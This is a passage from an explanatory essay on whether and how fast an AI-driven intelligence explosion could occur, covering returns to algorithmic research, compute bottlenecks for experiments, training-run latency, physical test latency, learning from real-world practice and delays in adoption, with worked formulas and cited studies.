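With an r of 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after 41 months. Real software would reach some limit before then, but it might improve enormously first. With an r of 0.5, progress soon becomes very slow. A modest error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast completely.

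Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a likely source of error in estimates of r, which people usually calculate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Some methods work much better in large training runs. Using invented numbers, Davidson supposes that a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers such a method and then buys much more compute, some of the apparent software gain comes from hardware. During a software explosion there would be little new hardware, so this part of the gain would disappear.

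Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with one from only a few months earlier, and compute grows little in that time. But this may understate its importance. In another of Davidson's hypothetical examples, the usual method gives a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, while a fairer test at the old model's scale gives 2.5-fold. Correcting for this would lower the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. That would cut an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, turning an explosion into a slowdown, but it would hardly matter if r were 3.

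### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Another weakness of a single number such as r is that it treats many cheap, mediocre researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard economic model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

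Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Different tasks can stand in for each other only to a limited extent, so the tasks that AI can't do become a bottleneck. Even if AI labour were free and unlimited, the most research that a laboratory could produce is

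human research alone × (1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limits are:

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit on research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.3 times as much |
| 50 percent | 6 times |
| 90 percent | 370 times |

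A laboratory whose AI could do only half the tasks would therefore gain at most sixfold, however cheap that AI became. Software that only makes AI cheaper can replace hardware up to that limit. To gain more, the laboratory needs AI that can do tasks that its current AI can't.

Capability isn't enough by itself either, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of AI workers. Suppose a laboratory's chips can do as much work as its human staff. Once AI can do half the tasks, people can focus on the other half, and total research doubles. If AI then learned the remaining tasks without becoming more efficient, research would not increase, because the laboratory would have the same total labour for the same tasks.

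Progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if the returns Tadepalli calculates for capability and efficiency both exceed 1. The paper estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), but these intervals are wide. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

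In the simulations, an explosion never occurred when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth, but occurred 85 percent of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of algorithmic efficiency would do more than any other data to settle the question. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so the 49 percent figure may be too high.

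### Faster at AI research, but at what else?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which is skill at AI research, from broad ability. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes narrow ability but not broad ability. Broad ability could lag far behind, for example because nobody had enough data on work such as nursing or negotiation.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is too neat. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover other subjects with easily checked answers, including mathematics and much of programming. It would have some economic effects, but they would be very uneven.

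Progress already shows signs of such unevenness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures of capability, starting around when companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such constraints.

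AI may also improve some parts of its own development much faster than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain. Further work on the improved process could save at most another 0.5 units. Other gains have a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of their potential, AI can improve it twofold at most.

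AI can probably most easily improve the parts of software that take little compute to test, such as how fast a finished model runs. New model designs are harder because testing one can take a large training run. Data may be easier to improve than it seems. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements by training models on different versions. This matters because Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute than better models had.

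If a growth spurt stalled, the spike would be lower. If the acceleration continued but stayed narrow, the spike would still be high and fast, but it would affect the wider economy less, at least at first. It would also bring in less money. In the loop Cunningham and colleagues describe, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips, but this depends on broad capability. A company whose AI excelled only at AI research would have to rely mainly on investors for new hardware or make do with the chips it already had.

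## Does AI research run short of computing power for experiments?

The usual reply to the software objection is that testing new algorithms requires hardware. If a company's chips are already running experiments, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. The software feedback loop could then stall even if AI became very good at research. Tadepalli acknowledges that this could happen.

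Experiments already use a large part of companies' research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

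This spending shows that companies value experiments, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer of them.

### What unlimited researchers could do with fixed compute

Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula that links inputs to output. The usual one here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is the pace of research, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research however much labour a company adds.

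Suppose compute (K) and AI labour (L) both start at 1 and a is 0.5, so the speed of research (F) also starts at 1. If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Research can therefore speed up at most 2-fold if ρ is −1, and at most 32-fold if ρ is −0.2.

A company might get quite close to unlimited labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it would leave nothing for customers. Leading companies employ thousands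 of researchers, so their research labour might grow about 10,000-fold:

| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 10,000 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.3-fold | 5.7-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 15-fold | 32-fold |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 36-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 100-fold | No limit |

Small differences in σ therefore have very large effects. Any ceiling also rises in proportion to K, so a company that doubled its experimental compute would double the ceiling.

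The ceiling also depends on the weight a, and 0.5 is only a convenient guess. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a equals compute's share of research spending at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32-fold to 7.6-fold. Outsiders can't calculate compute's share for every company because, for example, Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

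In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what σ implies for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, more AI labour always means more research, and the outcome depends on whether that extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so extra AI labour eventually stops helping. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

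A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a burst of rapid progress. At 15 times the current pace, a company would do a year's research in less than a month, at least until ideas became much harder to find.

### Two estimates that disagree

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. One study of American manufacturing found a value of about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up to roughly sixfold. Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With a at 0.5, that range puts the ceiling on the speed-up between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

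Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by about σ × 10 percent. A large shift towards compute therefore suggests that compute can easily replace researchers.

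Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from this pattern. If that is right, a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As companies train larger models, they may need larger experiments to find out what works at that size. The number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs is

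E = x × research compute / training compute

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The cost of one such experiment has risen even though compute has become cheaper, because training runs have grown so fast. If the price of compute falls tenfold while training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies did not respond to the higher cost by relying more on researchers, as they would if researchers were a good substitute.

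With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The same data therefore suggest that compute is either no obstacle or an absolute one, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. That counts against the higher estimate, but it doesn't show that the lower one is right. The higher estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, and that value would cap the speed-up at roughly 300-fold.

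The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on other research compute as on final training runs. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. The frontier-experiment estimate is more vulnerable to this problem, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

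The staff figures are rough as well. They include people in sales and operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. The model also treats all researchers as equally good.

Research published in 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate of σ. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments must grow that fast.

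A company could test whether its AI research runs short of computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

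OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding assistants for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so the shift suggests that OpenAI sees value in extra labour even without extra experiments, although the share may have started out tiny.

### A field with one slow researcher

Commenters on Davidson's argument have objected that the ceiling depends on an assumption about current conditions. A hypothetical field might have all of today's compute but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than most people. Somebody in that field could set K and L to 1, a to 0.5 and ρ to −0.5, and conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress at most fourfold. That conclusion is absurd, because today's companies make progress far more than four times as fast as that one person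 could.

The mistake is setting a to 0.5, which assumes that a little more compute would help as much as a little more labour. In the one-researcher field, more compute would be almost useless because nobody could use the compute already there. The formula gives a sensible answer if today's companies are the starting point instead. With the same ρ and a thousandth of today's labour, research would be about 270 times slower than it is now, and unlimited colleagues would speed it up about 1,000-fold from that slower pace.

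So the calculation depends on evidence that neither input is already close to worthless. There is some evidence of this, since companies pay leading researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute. This supports an intermediate value of a, though not 0.5 in particular.

A stronger objection comes from past growth in compute and labour. One commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four at most. If labour and raw compute were strong complements (a low σ), companies should by now have more compute than they could use and be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Instead, they want as much as they can get. A low σ for raw compute is therefore hard to believe, but σ could still be low for near-frontier experiments, because their number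 has not grown in the same way.

### Ways around a shortage of compute

Forethought argues that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, higher than in most other industries. One reason it gives is that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research, because economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust those estimates, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

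Studies over longer periods tend to find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks, but they would still have to find out which new ways of working were better, and that could itself take experiments.

Forethought also points out that, in principle, enough AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing all of the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This wouldn't help a company with fixed hardware, because the AI researchers would run on chips too, and they would do the arithmetic much less efficiently than chips running the network directly.

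**Better researchers.** Economic studies mostly count workers, but AIs doing research could also become smarter and faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold, slightly more than the maximum speed-up possible at ρ = −0.4. If they are right, the estimate from manufacturing is too low, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

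Forethought's belief that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible is also largely a judgement. It draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help, and a sceptic could disagree.

A laboratory doesn't have to test every idea at full size. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

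This avoids the bottleneck only if experiments keep shrinking relative to the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, better algorithms equally reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Making experiments smaller than the largest models by a fixed factor x raises the number of experiments only once. AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small tests, or the company would have to stop making its largest models more capable for a while.

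Small tests can also miss methods that work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving the algorithms further does nothing. Reality is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because their compute was growing. With fixed hardware, they might look for other kinds.

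Forethought's best evidence on this point is that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If experiments of that size were essential, progress should have slowed, unless researchers were the scarcer input for most of that time. This makes a σ near zero unlikely, but compute could still be a moderate bottleneck.

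**Better choice of experiments.** Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. Early evidence suggests that AI can also help choose research directions. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in AI research with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

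But the gains from choosing better experiments are limited. If 90 percent of a laboratory's experiments were wasted, running only the useful ones would make it ten times as productive with the same compute. After that, better choices could add nothing more, and progress would slow again as good ideas became harder to find.

**Other routes to progress.** Some ways of improving AI need relatively little compute, such as writing better instructions for a model or building better software around it. Forethought argues that a shortage of compute can block an explosion only if it blocks every route, since companies would switch to whichever one worked best. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might even abandon machine learning for systems they design by hand, though for several decades methods that use more compute have usually worked better. They attribute that trend to compute growing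 much faster than research labour, and argue that in an explosion on fixed hardware, labour would grow faster than compute. So far there is little evidence that low-compute routes could produce much progress by themselves.

After accounting for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between about 0.5 and 2. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so their range includes both outcomes. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite these bottlenecks. For the values of ρ it favours, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but might stop the later ones. In that case, a shortage of computing power for experiments would lower the peak of a spike without slowing its start much.

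### Waiting for a model to finish training

A new model can't help with research until it has finished training, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. This delay is separate from the shortage of experimental compute. Suppose each generation of models takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI did the research ten times faster, a generation would take 3.9 months instead of 12. Even if the research took no time, a generation would still take three months, so progress could be at most four times as fast.

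Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models had multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It argued that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expected the trend to reach that limit around 2027. During an intelligence explosion, companies would probably prefer much shorter runs, because a model could be out of date before it was ready.

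Better algorithms make shorter runs possible. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a company can cut training time to a third and still train its next model with ten times the effective compute. Eth and Davidson calculate what happens if every run takes a fixed fraction k of the time that the previous one took. The total time for any number of runs is then less than

length of the first run / (1 − k)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than eight months. If each later run takes nine tenths as long as the one before, they take less than 20 months. If the first run takes three months instead, these limits rise to 12 and 30 months. Davidson used a separate, simple model to estimate that retraining would make going from automated AI research to superhuman AI take between one and three times as long.

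The calculation assumes that companies can keep shortening training indefinitely while making models better. Any efficiency gain they use to shorten training can't also be used to make models more capable. They could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that could go.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens if training can't become arbitrarily short. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. Many economic models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, which lets capability reach infinity on a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, because only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period.

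Growth could still be extremely fast. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of its current capability, on an arbitrary scale. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If every generation took three months, those five steps would take 15 months.

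## How much has to be learned from the physical world?

Physical experiments, like training runs, have a minimum duration, because cells take time to grow, materials to age and patients to recover. Test latency is the time one real-world experiment takes, however clever the experimenter is. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gives the example of drug development. Making a new molecule takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

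Latency causes the longest delays when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a project needs ten such experiments, each lasting a month and followed by a month of analysis. The project takes 20 months. An AI that did the analysis instantly would finish in 10 months, and more intelligence or money would not reduce that further. If the ten experiments were independent, a laboratory could run them all in the same month.

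Test latency supports premise 4, that nothing cheap can replace the inputs, in a way that energy and chips do not. A company can buy more chips, but it can't speed up an experiment that depends on how fast mice age. If the argument works, a spike would happen more slowly but still reach the same height.

### Luuk's model

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, treats science as a search through a pool of hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. An agent picks one hypothesis at a time and tests it. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, the agent recognises the best productive hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share r of the pool is productive. So the probability of picking a productive hypothesis is

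β + (1 − β)r

Luuk compares an ordinary agent, with a β of 0.1, to a superintelligent one with a β of 0.9. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the ordinary agent picks a good one 19 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) and the superintelligent agent 91 percent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The superintelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times faster. The advantage depends on how rare good ideas are:

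| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Ordinary agent succeeds | Superintelligent agent succeeds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 55 percent | 95 percent | 1.7-fold |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 91 percent | 4.8-fold |
| 1 percent | 10.9 percent | 90.1 percent | 8.3-fold |
| Close to zero | 10 percent | 90 percent | 9-fold |

The speed-up can't exceed 0.9 / 0.1, or ninefold, however hard the problem is.

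Luuk then ran simulations in which some discoveries become testable only after others. In the two settings that matter most here, agents began with a tenth of the useful knowledge, and nine in ten of the candidate hypotheses were worthless. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. These are the average times the agents needed to make every discovery open to them:

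| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical setting. But it ran about nine tests in both settings, so nearly all of the difference comes from Luuk's decision to make physical tests take 100 times as long. The physical setting also had more interactions between hypotheses. The simulation is therefore not evidence of how slow real science would be. It illustrates that intelligence saves time by avoiding wasted tests but doesn't shorten the necessary ones.

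Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Superintelligence has little to speed up when good ideas are plentiful. It gives a large advantage on problems where good ideas are rare, but in physical science such problems also need slow tests. A large speed-up can still matter even if every test is slow, which weakens the dilemma. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would finish in about ten months and the ordinary agent in more than seven years.

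### Quicker tests, more tests and simulated tests

The ninefold ceiling comes from placing the ordinary agent at 0.1 on this scale, but nobody has measured where human scientists belong. If they belonged at 0.001, the ceiling for an agent at 0.9 would be 900-fold. Luuk also simulated an agent that chose almost entirely at random, and the superintelligent agent beat it 82-fold in the physical setting.

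Capping β at 1 matters little when the list of tests is fixed, since nobody can choose from it better than perfectly. But a clever scientist can also design better tests, and the model leaves this out by giving every test a fixed cost and a yes-or-no answer about one hypothesis. If one experiment could settle three hypotheses, three experiments could replace the nine tests.

An AI might also invent a quicker test. Luuk replies that developing the new test and checking it against the old one also takes time, but acknowledges that later tests could then be much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. Suppose a new method takes 300 units of time to develop and cuts each later test from 100 units to 10. Nine tests would then take 390 units, including development, instead of 900. With only two tests left, developing the method would take longer than it saved. Quicker tests therefore help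 most in long research programmes, which are also the ones that latency delays most.

Running many tests at once can make up for poor choices about what to test. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models generated about 700,000 possible genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers chose 285 of them, made the DNA and put it into *E. coli*, and 16 produced working viruses. Finding the first success by testing the 285 one at a time in random order would have taken about 17 rounds on average, but testing them all together took one.

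In Luuk's simulation, a laboratory that could test every hypothesis at once would hardly need intelligence to choose among them. The time needed would depend on the longest chain of discoveries that build on one another. In reply to this objection, Luuk similarly argues that parallel tests widen the search but don't shorten the wait for a decisive result, and that they require laboratories and permission to use them. The length of those chains in real science therefore matters more than the value of β, but the model can't determine that length.

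Simulation can replace some tests. Many modern drugs work by binding to a chosen target, and designing a small protein that does this has historically taken engineers months. Anthropic's models did this design work in 48-hour sessions, using existing software to predict which candidates would fold and fit the target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. They produced working proteins for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Checking the results in a laboratory still took weeks, so faster design shortened only part of the process.

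A simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on. Luuk argues that even a good theory becomes knowledge only after a test, citing the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but didn't detect until 2012. That standard is stricter than engineering needs. An AI that was 95 percent sure of a prediction could often act on it and find out later whether it was right, especially if a mistake would do little harm. But a 5 percent chance that a new drug would poison patients would be far too high.

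### Does skill need practice?

Luuk's agents already know how to do research and only have to find out facts. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that skills also have to come from the world. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers could then teach itself to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's disease. A system can't get good at most things without practising on real problems and getting real feedback.

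Reed says that for most kinds of work, the training data consist of commentary on the work, with no record of anyone doing it. Training a model on such data is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work, and programmers share it on the website GitHub. Reed says, "There is no Github for closing a Series B," which is a round of start-up fundraising.

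The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Isolated AI researchers would have to judge their progress by test scores, which might keep rising after real ability had stopped improving. Reed notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If grading is that unreliable in programming, it is likely to be worse in fields such as diplomacy.

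One reply is that AI could learn from much less data, since people need far fewer examples than today's models do. Reed answers that greater efficiency is useless when there are no relevant data. That is true, but few fields have none, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person might need only a few months in a job. Copies could also pool their experience. If 10,000 copies each worked in a different office for a month, they would collect more than 800 years of experience, though they still couldn't find out in that month whether a five-year strategy had worked.

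The other reply is that practice in simulations might carry over to the real world. Reed doubts this for anything that depends on other people's choices, because there is no data on what customers prefer until someone offers them a product. Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could develop a general method for learning on the job, since they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on.

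In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss what evidence would show how much AI has to learn from the physical world. Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn unusual cases from real work in real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can develop. Cotra asks what would happen if training on games, code and other simulated tasks carried over to messier ones. Narayanan agrees that this would count strongly against such a limit. He would also change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably handle a task such as planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

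The evidence so far mostly supports Reed, since AI companies still buy training tasks one profession at a time. However, Reed calls part of the argument a guess. The argument is also mainly about how many fields a spike would reach. It gives no reason to expect a slower spike in AI research, where the data centre itself supplies the problems and the feedback, or in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answers. If Reed is right, such a spike would take longer to spread to other fields.

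### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

A search in September 2026 shows how much an AI can learn from measurements that people have already made. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model a single instruction to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Working for 21.5 hours without human input, 949 agent sessions searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

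One report described an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. An agent reading the DNA beside the gene had found evenly spaced repeats similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents used 215.6 million tokens, which would cost about $3,200 at $15 per million, the price in Mechanize's example.

The physical work went more slowly. Anthropic's scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. When they announced the result on 23 September, they had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it acted on those RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the system's function is unknown, and it was still unknown in early October.

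Two weeks is too short to conclude much from this. CRISPR itself is a more useful comparison. Biologists first described its repeats in 1987 and showed only in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses. Most of those 20 years passed because few people were working on the question, not because any one experiment was slow. A large team of AI researchers could avoid that kind of delay.

The finding's originality is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on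 users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If people did guide the agents, the 21.5 hours exclude some of the human work behind the discovery. Even so, the case suggests that some discoveries can be made from existing databases with little new measurement. An AI that could read all of those databases might make a burst of progress in biology before the time needed for tests began to slow it down.

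### Delays in use

The obstacles described so far delay learning. Other delays begin only when somebody knows what to do and tries to do it. These make a spike less consequential, but they don't make it slower or lower. Medicine has both kinds. A clinical trial takes years partly because nobody yet knows whether the drug works, which is a delay in learning. The wait for a regulator to review the results is a delay in use.

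The economist Tyler Cowen expects the main delays to come in putting AI's output to use. Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would depend on how fast regulators approved them. He also cites slow adopters and workers who hate AI as obstacles. Government and other slow-changing sectors, he adds, make up a large part of the economy, and their share tends to grow as other sectors become more productive.

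In some teams, the weakest member sets the productivity of the whole group. Cowen thinks people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI, so much of the AI's extra intelligence will be wasted. He guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy would be about 16 percent larger after 30 years than it would have been without AI. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to 40 years.

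Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, agrees about drugs, since trials need real patients and researchers need time to recruit, dose and monitor them. He also describes a study in which GPT-4.1 repeated and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about 12 years. But the model couldn't email researchers for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Such gaps caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

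Cowen's drug example assumes that the extra ideas are no better than the old ones. If one drug in ten now passes its trials and AI raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Better predictions of which drugs will work would therefore help even if regulators and patients stayed as slow as they are now.

Luuk's simulations suggest that compulsory delays slow the most capable agents by the largest proportion. In the digital setting, Luuk added ten points at which an agent had to wait 20 times as long as usual for authorisation. The ordinary agent's total time rose from 90 to 146 units and the superintelligent agent's from 10.5 to 51.5, so the superintelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The extra waiting made less proportional difference to the ordinary agent because it was already wasting so much time.

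But these delays don't affect everyone equally. Cotra argues that replacing every job would have to wait for the most cautious adopters, whereas the first explosive consequences need to occur in only one place. Harmful uses could come early because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them in the same way. For example, a criminal can attack a computer network without the kind of regulatory approval a drug company needs to sell a medicine.

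Delays in use can also make an AI's effects more abrupt when they do arrive. Mollick observes that AI could plan a good slide presentation more than a year before image generators became good enough to draw one, at which point the whole task became possible at once. If thousands of promising drugs were waiting for approval and a government simplified its rules, the effects of several years of progress could arrive together.

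### Estimating one technology at a time

General arguments about friction can't establish whether AI would take two years or fifty to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that some researchers choose one technology, define it precisely, state their assumptions about the AI (number of copies, speed and physical tools), and estimate how long development would take.

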